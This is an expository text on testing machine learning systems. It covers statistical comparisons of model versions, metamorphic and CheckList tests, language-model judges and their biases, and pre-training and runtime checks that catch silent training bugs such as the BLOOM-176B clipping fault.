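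These numbers are for one comparison. If the retailer makes 200 comparisons on every build and wants 95% of good builds to pass them all, each comparison needs a significance level of about 0.026%. That raises the number of trials from 1,770 to roughly 4,600. Most teams would do better to reserve statistical tests for a few important measures and use exact tests wherever the code allows them.

### Paired comparisons and correlated trials

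The 1,770 trials assume that each version gets its own random sample of requests. Giving both versions the same requests is usually much more efficient, because easy requests tend to succeed with both and hard ones to fail with both. Only requests on which the versions differ show which is better. If the old version alone succeeds on a share b of requests and the new version alone on a share c, then v₁ + v₂ in the formula becomes

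b + c − (b − c)²

Suppose b is 5% and c is 2%, which again gives a fall of three points. The variance is then 0.0691 instead of 0.2031, and the retailer needs about 600 requests, each run with both versions, for a total of 1,200 trials instead of 3,540. The size of this reduction depends on how often the versions agree. If their outcomes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 20% of requests, and pairing would not reduce the number of trials.

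*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies paired tests to agents that attempt each task several times. It compares each task's number of successes under two settings with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size. The test can detect an improvement from one success in three attempts to two in three, which would not show in a count of the tasks an agent always completes.

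Pairing training runs by seed helps much less. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, changing one bit of one weight produced nearly as much variation as changing the seed, so the old and new code will usually give unrelated results even from the same seed.

Correlation within a sample has the opposite effect and makes the test weaker. Suppose the retailer reaches 1,770 trials by running 354 requests five times each. Five attempts at an easy request mostly give the same answer, so they contain less information than five different requests. With m attempts per request and a correlation of ρ between attempts at the same request, n trials are worth only

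n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,770 trials are worth 590. The same applies to ten rewordings of one complaint, or to a test set in which many messages come from a few customers.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance of agents' scores into variance between tasks and variance between runs of the same task. ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks. When ρ is high, adding new tasks improves the estimate of an agent's score more than repeating old ones, but when ρ is low, repeats help nearly as much. In a comparison of two versions, pairing their results on the same tasks recovers much of the precision lost to correlation between runs, because both versions face the same easy and hard tasks.

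### The rule of three

For rare failures, the retailer may want an upper limit on the failure rate instead of a comparison. Suppose its agent handles 300 randomly chosen requests without once promising a forbidden refund. If the true rate of such promises is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

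(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), so np is about −ln 0.05, or 2.996. The limit is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or 20 forbidden promises a day at 2,000 daily requests. The retailer would need 30,000 clean trials to bring the limit down to one in 10,000. If one trial fails, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

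The rule also explains why FLASH records values instead of only counting passes. Thirty passes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 10%. If all thirty values are far from the threshold, they are much stronger evidence of a low failure rate, although that conclusion depends on assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

The rule of three assumes that the test requests resemble those customers will send and that the tester recognises every failure. If an automatic check misses half of the forbidden promises, 300 trials with no detected failures give an upper limit of about 2% instead of 1%. The retailer also has to restart the count after changing the model or prompt, unless it has some other reason to believe that the failure rate has not risen.

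Safety-critical industries need far lower failure rates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 340 years.

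Butler and Finelli made this argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote. The calculated failure rate can then be extremely low, but only if the programs fail independently, and showing that they do would again take an infeasible amount of testing.

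Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian statistics. If a system has run for t hours without failing, and the tester began with no information about its failure rate, the probability that it will survive another s hours is t/(t + s). After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of surviving a thousand more is therefore only 50%. A tester who wants greater confidence needs other evidence, such as a proof or experience with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

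### Can an agent succeed every time?

Agents can vary in more ways than classifiers. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that when an agent fails a test, developers may not be able to tell whether the cause is a defect, an unlucky choice of words or a change in the outside systems the agent uses. They recommend tests that check the distribution of results over repeated runs.

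The usual measure of consistency is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task. It comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer service. A different measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, so it rises with k while pass^k falls. One success may be enough for an agent that writes code and can check its own attempts, but an agent that issues refunds needs to be right every time.

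If the attempts are independent and every task has the same success rate p, then pass^k is pᵏ. An agent with a 90% success rate would then succeed on all eight of eight attempts for about 43% of tasks. But an agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, and its pass^k is 90% for any k. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that the formula pᵏ often fails in practice.

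A tester who has made n attempts at a task and seen c successes can estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With four successes in five attempts, four of the ten possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Raising the observed 80% success rate to the third power gives 51%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average because the observed rate is uncertain.

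Sediqin and colleagues ran five agents on 108 long professional tasks, five times each, leaving out runs in which the infrastructure had failed. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of tasks changed between "pass", "partial" and "fail" from run to run. One agent passed 19.3% of single runs, and they estimate that it would pass five runs in a row 13.8% of the time. If every task had been equally hard for it, that estimate would have been about 0.03%, so most of its successes came from tasks that it could do repeatedly. The 13.8% is probably somewhat too high, because they calculate it by raising each task's observed success rate to the fifth power. They also cite an analysis of 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, in which scores differed by up to six points depending on which run the analysts counted.

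Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, five times each. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. The score is 1 if all attempts agree and 0 if half succeed, and four successes in five give only 0.36. Average consistency was low for all the models, even with the temperature set to zero where the provider allowed it. Overall reliability, which also included robustness and the accuracy of the models' stated confidence, improved much less than task accuracy over the two years. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to attempt a task. The comparison used only one agent program for each set of tasks,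 and the 26 customer service tasks are a small sample.

Consistency can also be high because an agent keeps making the same mistake, and the formula (2p − 1)² gives a perfect score to five failures out of five. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests decisions in multi-stage data analysis, reports both consistent success and consistent failure over three attempts. On the "stop" group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it passed every attempt at any task it passed once. On the "divert" group, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero and the best reached 11%, with the same failures recurring across attempts.

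## What can be tested when the right answer is unknown?

The statistical tests in the last section need a way to tell success from failure. Clerks' labels provide this for the retailer's held-out messages, but not for new messages or the replies that its language model drafts. Without labels, testers can still check whether the outputs for related inputs are consistent, write simple inputs whose answers are obvious, or use another language model to grade the outputs.

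### Metamorphic relations

Suppose a tester has a program that computes sines but no correct values to check its results against. For every x, sin(x) = sin(π − x), so the tester can run the program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234 (about 1.908) and check that the two results match. A program that wrongly treats its input as degrees returns 0.0215 and 0.0333. Because these differ, the tester knows that the program has a bug, even without knowing the correct answer, 0.9438.

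A rule like this is a metamorphic relation. The computer scientist T. Y. Chen and his colleagues proposed testing programs with such rules in 1998. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the general form for a program f and two or more inputs as

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Rᵢ is a relation between the inputs and Rₒ is a relation between the outputs. In the sine example, Rᵢ is x₂ = π − x₁ and Rₒ is f(x₁) = f(x₂). The test fails if Rᵢ holds and Rₒ does not.

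A program that returns 2 sin(x) passes this test. It fails a second one, sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, because the left side comes to 4. But a program that returns −sin(x) passes both. A correct sine program must satisfy both relations, but satisfying them doesn't prove that a program is correct.

### Three relations for the message classifier

The retailer knows that some details, such as the customer's name, should not affect a message's category. If x₂ is the message x₁ with "Anna Schmidt" changed to "Mohammed Khan", then f(x₁) should equal f(x₂). If they differ, the model might have learned to associate certain names with complaints.

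Another relation uses the classifier's probabilities. Adding the sentence "I would like my money back" to a message should not lower the probability of refunds:

p_refunds(x₂) ≥ p_refunds(x₁)

This check can reveal a problem even when the category stays the same, but it would miss a bug that cuts off every message after the greeting, because the probability would not change. A stricter relation, which requires the probability to rise unless it is already close to 1, would catch that bug too.

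The retailer can also test its training code by renumbering the ten categories, retraining, and translating the predictions back to the old numbering. Renumbering should make no difference, so an algorithm without randomness should produce exactly the same predictions as before, apart from ties. Correct training runs of a neural network disagree on some messages when their random seeds differ, so the retailer can only check that renumbering causes no more disagreement than changing the seed.

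### What a violation proves

If the name relation is valid and the classifier gives the two versions of a message different categories, at least one of the categories is wrong. The test does not show which one. Even so, the retailer can use violations to put a lower limit on the error rate. Let v be the share of pairs that violate the relation, and let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates on the original and the edited messages. Every violating pair contains at least one error, so

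v ≤ e₁ + e₂

If 6% of pairs violate the relation, the two error rates average at least 3%, and the retailer has learned this without labelling anything.

Passing these tests puts no upper limit on a classifier's error rate. A classifier that sends every message to billing satisfies the name relation and every other relation that requires the category to stay the same. It also passes the weaker form of the "money back" test, since its probabilities never fall. A tester can catch it with an edit that should change the answer, such as replacing "My blender arrived late" with "My blender arrived broken". *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* pairs the two kinds of edit for this reason. A "must-hold" edit adds a redundant sentence confirming that the quantities in a problem are exact, while a "must-change" edit might reverse a comparison or scale a quantity.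 A model that has memorised the answer to the original problem will pass the must-hold test but fail the must-change test.

These tests assume that the edit has the intended effect on the meaning. Suppose a tool replaces words with synonyms and turns "My toothbrush won't charge" into "My toothbrush won't bill". The classifier may then move the message from technical faults to billing. The test would report a violation, but it would be a false alarm because the new label is reasonable for the edited message.

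### Planted and real faults in classical classifiers

Xie, Ho and colleagues tried the method on two algorithms in Weka, a popular open-source machine learning package (*Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, 2010). The first, k-nearest neighbours, finds the k training examples closest to a new input and returns their most common label. The second, naive Bayes, estimates how likely each input value is under each label and multiplies these probabilities together.

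One paper lists 11 relations that should hold between the training data and the prediction. For instance, the predicted label should stay the same if a tester reorders the columns, multiplies every value by a constant, adds a column with the same value in every row, or duplicates all the training examples that have the predicted label.

Some relations that look safe can fail even when the program is working correctly. For example, removing every example of one label can change a prediction of another label. Suppose that, of the seven nearest neighbours of a message, three are billing, two are refunds and two are delivery, so the algorithm returns billing. If the tester removes all the delivery examples, the next two nearest may both be refunds, and the algorithm then returns refunds by four votes to three. Xie and colleagues therefore checked which relations had to hold for each algorithm.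 They treated violations of the others only as behaviour that might surprise a user.

On randomly generated data, Weka's k-nearest neighbours violated none of the relations that had to hold, but its naive Bayes violated several. One cause was that Weka rounded numerical values to multiples of the average gap between them, which discarded information. Another was that it added one to the count of every label before calculating label frequencies. With eight training examples and six possible labels, a label that never occurred in the data received a probability of 1/14, or about 7%. Xie and colleagues count this as a defect and suggest making the step optional. Calling it a defect is debatable, because adding one to each count is a standard technique for small datasets, and a developer who chose it deliberately would say that the relation was wrong.

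To measure how many faults the relations could find, they also planted small faults in the code. The relations exposed 19 of 24 in k-nearest neighbours and 20 of 26 in naive Bayes. Seven of the 11 survivors could not have affected the results of these tests at all. One of the faults that the relations caught was in the line that adds up the squared differences between two examples, column by column:

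```
result = diff * diff;    // should be: result += diff * diff;
```

With this fault, the distance between two examples depends only on the last column. Yet on the easiest simulated dataset, the faulty program misclassified only 1.55% of examples. The correct program misclassified 0.06%, but a developer who hadn't seen that figure would have had little reason to suspect a fault. Reordering the columns exposed the fault by putting a different column last. Five faulty versions of the naive Bayes program had the same error rate as the correct one to two decimal places, so measuring accuracy on that dataset would not have revealed their faults.

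The tests needed many inputs because reordering the columns exposed the distance fault in only about 8% of the 300 pairs tried. How useful a relation was also depended on the algorithm. Multiplying the values by one constant and adding another exposed 18 faults in naive Bayes and none in k-nearest neighbours. *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (2018) extends the approach to image classifiers, including a deep network, and reports catching 71% of the implementation bugs.

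### CheckList

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) turned these ideas into CheckList, a general procedure for testing language software. The tester draws up a table whose rows are abilities the task requires, such as coping with negation, typing errors, names or the order of events. The columns are three types of test.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with obvious right answers, much like a group of unit tests. Testers can produce these inputs in bulk from templates. For software that judges whether a text is positive or negative, the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" gives "I didn't love the food" and "I can't say I like the service". Ten choices for each gap make 1,000 negative sentences. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another. A directional expectation test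 makes a change that should shift the answer in a particular direction, or at least not in the opposite direction. Invariance and directional expectation tests are metamorphic relations, so they work on unlabelled text.

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the commercial sentiment analysis services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, mostly on messages about airlines. Some of the services' failure rates were as follows.

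| Type of test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The food is not poor" should not be negative | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Minimum functionality | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" should not be negative | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Invariance | Replace San Jose with Denver | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Directional | Adding "You are lame" should not make the score more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

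These figures describe software from seven years ago, but the comparison with ordinary accuracy is still useful. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, which correctly classified 91.5% and 93.9% of the held-out sentences containing a negation. On the second test in the table, BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. BERT could still do well on the held-out sentences, apparently because few of them contained that kind of negation or because other words in them indicated the answer.

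The researchers then asked 18 people with experience of language software to spend two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those who worked without help found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth investigating, those given the list of abilities found 5.5, and those given both the list and the template tools found 6.2. Each group had only six people, so these numbers are rough, but most of the gain seems to have come from being reminded what to test. Microsoft's own team also found previously unknown bugs in its service in a session of about five hours, although it had already tested the service extensively.

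Passing such a test is weak evidence that a system has the ability being tested. All three commercial services correctly treated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the services were not unfair enough to fail a very simple test.

### Metamorphic tests of language models

Cho and colleagues did a much larger study of metamorphic testing on language models. They collected 191 relations for language tasks from 44 earlier papers and implemented 36 of them. They took 1,000 inputs from each of four datasets, which covered questions about a passage, logical inference, sentiment, and relationships between people or things named in a text. Ordinary code made simple edits to the inputs, such as adding typing errors, and a language model made harder ones, such as paraphrases. They ran about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2.

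The models violated the relations in 18% of tests on average, and GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%. Rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%, with the highest for swapping two names whose relationship runs in one direction. For example, a model that has said A is the parent of B should say that B is the child of A. All three models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

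The researchers read a sample of nearly 1,000 violations and judged 62% to be real faults and 38% to be false alarms. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the tool used in the study, reports that the false-alarm rate varied from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause was an edit that changed the text too much or too little. One edit turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. In other cases the comparison software failed to recognise that two outputs agreed, for instance when both meant that the answer was unknown but were worded differently. Two different answers can also both be right. Charles II, for example, was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

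If the retailer ran 1,000 tests and got similar results, its staff would have to read 180 violations to find about 110 real faults. They could read less by using the tests to compare two versions of the software. The same flawed edits affect both versions, so a clear rise in the violation rate after a change is a warning even if nobody reads the individual cases. Cho and colleagues suggest automating this comparison.

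Because the datasets had labels, the researchers could also see how often the relations missed a wrong answer. The table gives the approximate share of all tests in each group.

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The original answer was wrong in about 37% of tests, but only 10% of all tests had both a wrong original answer and a violated relation. A model that misunderstands a question will often misunderstand a paraphrase in the same way. The 11% in the bottom left are cases the labels alone would not have exposed, usually because the model got the original right and the edited version wrong. Cho and colleagues present these as faults that ordinary testing misses, but the 11% includes false alarms.

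Violations were not always repeatable. When the researchers reran every failed test until each had ten results, 28% failed all ten times and 62% failed at least six times. They conclude that flakiness is not a major concern. That seems slightly optimistic, since the other 38% failed in half of the runs or fewer, and a team that acted on a single violation would often fail to reproduce it.

After confirming a violation, a team must decide how to fix it. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview from the same research group, notes that a team can change the prompt or filter the outputs, but that the cause may lie in the weights of a model somebody else trained. *From Principles to Practice* describes repairs to a model that classified farmland from satellite images. The model had strong overall accuracy, but in 47.2% of cases it violated a rule about how its output should change as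 a measure of vegetation rises. The developers added a step after the model to enforce that rule, and retrained the model on altered images to fix violations of two other rules. The overall violation rate fell from 24.1% to 3.8%. For the vegetation rule, fewer violations are not evidence that the model itself improved, because the added step corrects the output whatever the model has learned.

Somebody still has to choose the relations. Marijan and Gotlieb say writing them is laborious for systems with a large range of possible inputs, and hope that machine learning can automate some of the work. A catalogue of 191 relations helps with typing errors and paraphrases, but it contains nothing specific to the retailer, such as its rule about burning batteries.

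### Language models as judges

Relations are of limited use for testing the replies that the retailer's language model drafts. Two good replies to the same complaint may share few words, and a polite, fluent reply can still promise a refund that the rules forbid. Ordinary code can check that a reply contains the order number, but it cannot easily recognise a promise in every wording.

Many teams therefore use a second language model as the test oracle. They give this judge the customer's message, the reply and a set of criteria, and it returns a score or a pass/fail verdict. They can also give it two replies and have it pick the better one. A judge can be useful even if it couldn't write a perfect reply itself, because "Does this reply promise a refund?" is a much narrower question than "How should the company answer this customer?"

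*Before Bringing It Up* (2026) describes an early study by Zheng and colleagues, which found that language models used as judges agreed substantially with people but had three biases. Their choices depended partly on the order of the two answers (position bias). They also tended to prefer longer answers (verbosity bias) and answers they had written themselves (self-preference).

Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

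κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of cases in which the two agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared many judges and found a kappa of 0.309 for GPT-4o and 0.606 for GPT-5.4. A cheaper model, Kimi K2.5, reached 0.720 on JudgeBench, a benchmark for judges. If chance agreement is 50%, as it would be for a judge choosing evenly between two answers, these values correspond to about 65%, 80% and 86% agreement. They measure agreement with a benchmark's labels, so they do not show how often the judges would agree with the retailer's customers.

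Human preferences are an imperfect standard too, because they include the biases of the people who gave them. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) therefore treats them as a noisy target instead of the truth. If two of the retailer's clerks agree on only 85% of replies, a judge that agrees with one of them 85% of the time may be about as good as the other clerk.

Recent studies disagree about how large the biases still are. *Reliability without Validity* measured verbosity bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it tested, far smaller than in studies from 2023, but warns that it used only one set of instructions and one way of varying length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the models it tested still preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Some of its judges rewarded length regardless of content. Others marked answers down for padding but still preferred a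 complete answer to one cut short, as a good judge should. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), judges that handle images as well as text were more sensitive to length than to order, and tended to give their own outputs higher scores. These differences suggest that the size of a bias depends on the judge and the task, so measuring it on the retailer's own replies would be more informative than relying on a published figure.

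### Testing the judge

A judge is a learned model without a specification, so the methods for testing the classifier also apply to it. An engineer can swap the order of two replies and require the judge to choose the same one, which is a metamorphic relation. Another is that adding three sentences of empty politeness to a reply should not raise its score. For a minimum functionality test, the engineer can insert a forbidden promise into 100 good replies and count how many the judge catches. This test is necessary because a judge that passes every reply would satisfy the politeness relation.

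Using several judges does not remove the need for such tests. *Before Bringing It Up* notes that agreement between judges shows consistency but does not validate their judgments against what users prefer. Two models that both favour long replies will agree with each other even when users would prefer the shorter one.

The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of replies and compare their labels with the judge's. Suppose the judge catches 80% of the replies that break a rule and wrongly flags 3% of those that do not. If it flags 5% of all replies, the true share r of bad replies satisfies

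0.8r + 0.03(1 − r) = 0.05

which gives r of about 2.6%. More than half of the flagged replies are therefore fine, even though the judge is right about 97% of good replies. The retailer would have overestimated its problem by a factor of two if it had taken the judge's count at face value.

A bias matters most when it affects two versions of the software differently. Suppose a new prompt makes the replies 30% longer and the judge's average score goes up. The replies may have improved, or the judge may just score longer replies higher. *Before Bringing It Up* notes that using the same model to write both sets of replies does not solve this, because a change in procedure can shift the replies towards a style that the judge scores higher. The retailer could ask people to compare a sample of replies from the two versions, or compare only replies of similar length. It also has to repeat the measurement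 when it changes the judge's instructions or its provider updates the model behind it, because the 80% and 3% were measured on the old judge.

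## Which training bugs can unit tests and run-time checks catch?

Metamorphic tests and language-model judges mostly examine a finished model, but a bug in the training code is easier to fix when it is found earlier. Tests of the code can also often use an exact rule, unlike tests of the model's accuracy.

### Why training bugs stay silent

A wrong line in next_date produces a wrong date, but gradient descent adjusts a model's weights to fit whatever formula the training code computes, including any mistakes in it. Suppose a model predicts w₂ × w₁ × x, the right answer is 6x, and a bug keeps w₂ at its random starting value of 0.5. Training then moves w₁ to 12, and the predictions are perfect. In a real network, the other layers can rarely compensate completely, so the model ends up somewhat worse than it should be, but its loss still falls.

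Karpathy (2019) writes in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* that, most of the time, a misconfigured network will "train but silently work a bit worse". One of his examples is code that mirrors training images but not their labels. The network can learn to recognise mirrored images and reverse its predictions for them. In another, a programmer means to limit the size of the gradients but limits the loss instead, so training ignores the most unusual examples.

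A bug in the loss can even make training look better. Suppose the retailer fine-tunes the language model that drafts its replies. The software pads short replies with blank tokens, and a label mask excludes the blanks from the loss. If a reply has 50 real tokens with an average loss of 2.0, followed by 150 blanks, the correct loss is 2.0. If the mask wrongly includes the blanks, the model soon learns to predict them almost perfectly, and the average over all 200 positions drops to about 0.5. The loss falls faster than with correct code, but each real token has only a quarter of the influence it should have on the weights.

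Jia, Zhong and colleagues measured how often bugs stay silent in *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?* They made small edits, such as changing a plus sign to a minus, to a program that classifies film reviews and to the libraries it runs on, producing 1,832 faulty versions. About 60% of the versions trained without any visible error, and most of those did not differ significantly in accuracy from the original. Some of the edits may have had no effect on the model, so the share of harmful bugs that stay silent could be lower. They also point out that studies of real bugs can only include bugs that somebody noticed, which biases every collection of real bugs discussed below.

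A wrong prediction or disappointing accuracy does not prove that the training code has a bug. Ben Braiek and Khomh therefore built TheDeepChecker, a tool that checks properties of the training process before, during and after fitting the weights (*Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, 2022).

### Checks before training

Engineers can check many of these properties in seconds, before starting a long training run. Practitioners have recommended such checks in blog posts for years. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) collects 18 of them in a PyTorch library. An engineer supplies a model and one batch of data, and a single call runs the checks and then restores the model's previous state.

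One check looks at the initial loss. An untrained classifier should give each of C categories a probability of about 1/C, so its loss should be close to

−ln(1/C) = ln C

For the retailer's ten categories this is 2.30. A starting loss of 6.9, which is ln 1,000, would suggest that the model still has the 1,000 outputs of the pre-trained network it came from. A starting loss of 0.07 would suggest that the code divides the loss by the batch size, 32, one time too many. *Beyond Accuracy: An Empirical Study on Unit Testing in Open-source Deep Learning Projects* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program for predicting match results that always showed a loss of 0 and an accuracy of 100%. The programmer had applied softmax to a single output. Softmax makes the outputs add up to 1, so a single output is always exactly 1 and the loss is −ln 1, or 0.

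Checking the initial loss does not catch shuffled labels, because a model that gives each of C categories the same probability has a loss of ln C whatever the labels are. It does not catch the wrong label mask either, since an untrained model predicts blanks as badly as it predicts real tokens. A unit test can catch the mask bug by computing the loss for one reply, adding 20 blanks to the end, and checking that the loss stays the same.

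Other checks test that every trainable weight receives a gradient and changes after one training step. If a weight has no gradient, the programmer may have defined a layer and never used it, or cut the connection through which the gradient reaches it. A weight can also have a gradient and still not change if it is missing from the list of weights that the optimizer, the code that updates them, keeps. Engineers often adapt a pre-trained model by replacing its last layer. If the engineer created the optimizer before replacing the layer, the list still contains the old layer's weights, and the new layer keeps its random starting values throughout training.

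These checks can raise false alarms. Designers deliberately initialize the weights of some layers to zero, and the weights that feed into such a layer get a gradient of exactly zero on the first step. torchtest2 therefore reports a failure when a gradient is missing but only a warning when it is zero.

The output for one example should also not depend on the other examples in the batch. torchtest2 replaces the first example with a copy of the second and checks that the outputs for all the others stay the same. Checking this metamorphic relation exposes code that confuses the batch dimension with another, such as the position of a word in a message. The check runs the model in prediction mode because some layers combine examples on purpose during training.

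This check found a bug in GCViT, an image network in the popular library timm. GCViT cuts each image into windows and computes a summary of the whole image for all its windows to use. With two images, A and B, and two windows per image, the windows are in the order A, A, B, B, but the code supplied the summaries in the order A, B, A, B, so half of the windows used the wrong image's summary. An image's raw output scores, which had an average size of 0.21, changed by up to 0.01 depending on which other images were in the batch. Testing one image at a time would not have revealed the bug. The effect is far larger than the rounding differences that make a language model's output depend on server load. In a comparable network without the bug, the scores changed by at most 0.0000001.

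A similar check changes each input and requires some output to change. It found three language models in Hugging Face's transformers library that ignored the mask marking which tokens are padding, so padding could affect their predictions.

The best-known check is to train on a single batch until the model memorises it. A network with thousands of weights should easily learn the labels of 16 messages. If it cannot, the step size may be zero, or the loss may not be connected to the weights. But this check can miss wrong labels, because a network can memorise those too, and it can miss a layer stuck at random values, because the other layers can usually memorise the batch without it.

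### Results of torchtest2

Gwardys tested the tool by mutation, planting 17 kinds of silent bug in 103 models from widely used libraries. After improving the tool, he froze it and repeated the test on 191 models from families it had never been run on. He counted a bug as detected only if a method failed the faulty version and passed the original, since an alarm that also occurs without the bug is not evidence of it. He tested three simpler methods the same way: the checks from an older library called torchtest, a monitor that watched the loss, weights and gradients over 100 training steps, and memorising one batch. The table shows the percentage of bugs each method detected in the 191 unseen models, for some kinds of bug.

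| Planted bug | torchtest2 | Older torchtest | Training monitor | Memorise one batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A layer is never used | 94 | 76 | 87 | 0 |
| The optimizer omits the last layer | 94 | 76 | 87 | 2 |
| The step size is zero | 94 | 76 | 87 | 96 |
| Examples in a batch are mixed | 61 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Half of the input is ignored | 98 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Initial weights are ten times too large | 16 | 3 | 29 | 0 |
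| Dropout stays on during prediction | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| All planted bugs | 78 | 40 | 48 | 22 |

The table shows zero for dropout partly because it counts only failures. It excludes warnings because some designers leave dropout on deliberately, but torchtest2 gave a new or stronger warning in 70% of the dropout cases.

Checking that the model can memorise one batch did badly because most of these bugs do not stop the loss from falling. The version in the comparison was also lenient, since it required the loss to fall by only 10%. It missed a real bug that Gwardys reproduced, in which a programmer had accidentally frozen nearly every layer, including the new last one. torchtest2, which requires the loss to fall to 10% of its starting value, gave a warning. The check should therefore require the loss to get close to zero.

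Testing the tool itself also required real models. An early version passed its own test suite and a trial on random networks, but reported failures in 21 of the 103 unmodified models. Corrections reduced that number to four. Of the 191 unseen models, 11 failed without any planted bug. In most of these cases, the tool had correctly reported something about the model, such as that it contained weights it never used.

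The 78% is good evidence that the checks work on the faults they target. It can't be used to estimate the share of real bugs they would catch, because the same person chose the bugs and wrote the checks. Two collections of real bugs give a much lower figure. The first contains 28 reproduced PyTorch bugs from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, only three of which were of a kind torchtest2 could catch. Three of nine is a fairer figure, because 13 of the 28 caused crashes and six turned out to be questions, which leaves nine silent bugs. The second collection contains 18 silent training errors, and again torchtest2 could potentially catch three. Gwardys was able to port five of the six potentially catchable bugs to the test set-up, and torchtest2 flagged all five.

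A tool that checks only a model and one correctly prepared batch cannot find bugs elsewhere. The bugs it would miss were mostly in the code around the model. In one, the programmer had shuffled the inputs and labels separately. In another, the parallel processes that load data all had the same random seed, so they made identical random choices. Others were in software that coordinates several GPUs, and in GPU hardware that lost data during transfers.

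### The BLOOM-176B fault

The 18 errors come from *Training with Confidence*, in which Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe TrainCheck, a tool they built to look for errors during training. They first studied 88 silent errors with known causes, taken from software projects' bug reports, discussion forums and industrial reports.

| Location of the cause | Share of 88 errors |
|---|---|
| The user's own code | 32% |
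| Framework | 32% |
| Mathematical operations | 12% |
| Hardware and drivers | 12% |
| Compiler | 8% |
| Other | 4% |

Roughly two thirds of the errors were therefore outside the code the user had written, in places the user's unit tests would be unlikely to cover.

Their main example is BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion weights that Hugging Face trained in 2022 on 384 GPUs over three and a half months. Because the model was so large, the training software divided most layers among several GPUs. It copied the small normalisation layers to each GPU, and these copies should have stayed identical. The training also used gradient clipping, which scales down unusually large gradients. A bug in the DeepSpeed library applied clipping to the copied layers on only the first GPU. Whenever clipping took effect, the copies received different updates and drifted apart.

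The bug caused no crash and the loss looked normal, so it went unnoticed for ten days, until the developers came across it while investigating a different error. Otherwise, they would have found it only when they merged the copies into a single model. To measure the harm, Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model and merged its copies. Merging raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 training steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

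A test on one GPU cannot reveal this bug, because there is only one copy of each layer. The developers could have caught it with a simple check that all copies of a layer were equal after every step.

### How TrainCheck infers its rules

A rule like this one, which should hold at every step of a correct run, is a training invariant. Writing such rules by hand for every library function would take too long, and the libraries change often, so TrainCheck infers them from programs developers already trust, such as a library's official examples.

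TrainCheck runs these programs and records their calls to library functions and the changing state of the model and optimizer. It then generates candidate rules from templates. One template requires two values to be equal. A second requires one event to happen during another, such as some weights changing during every call to the optimizer's update function. A third requires certain calls to happen in a fixed order, such as clearing the old gradients before computing new ones. Two more restrict the arguments and outputs of functions.

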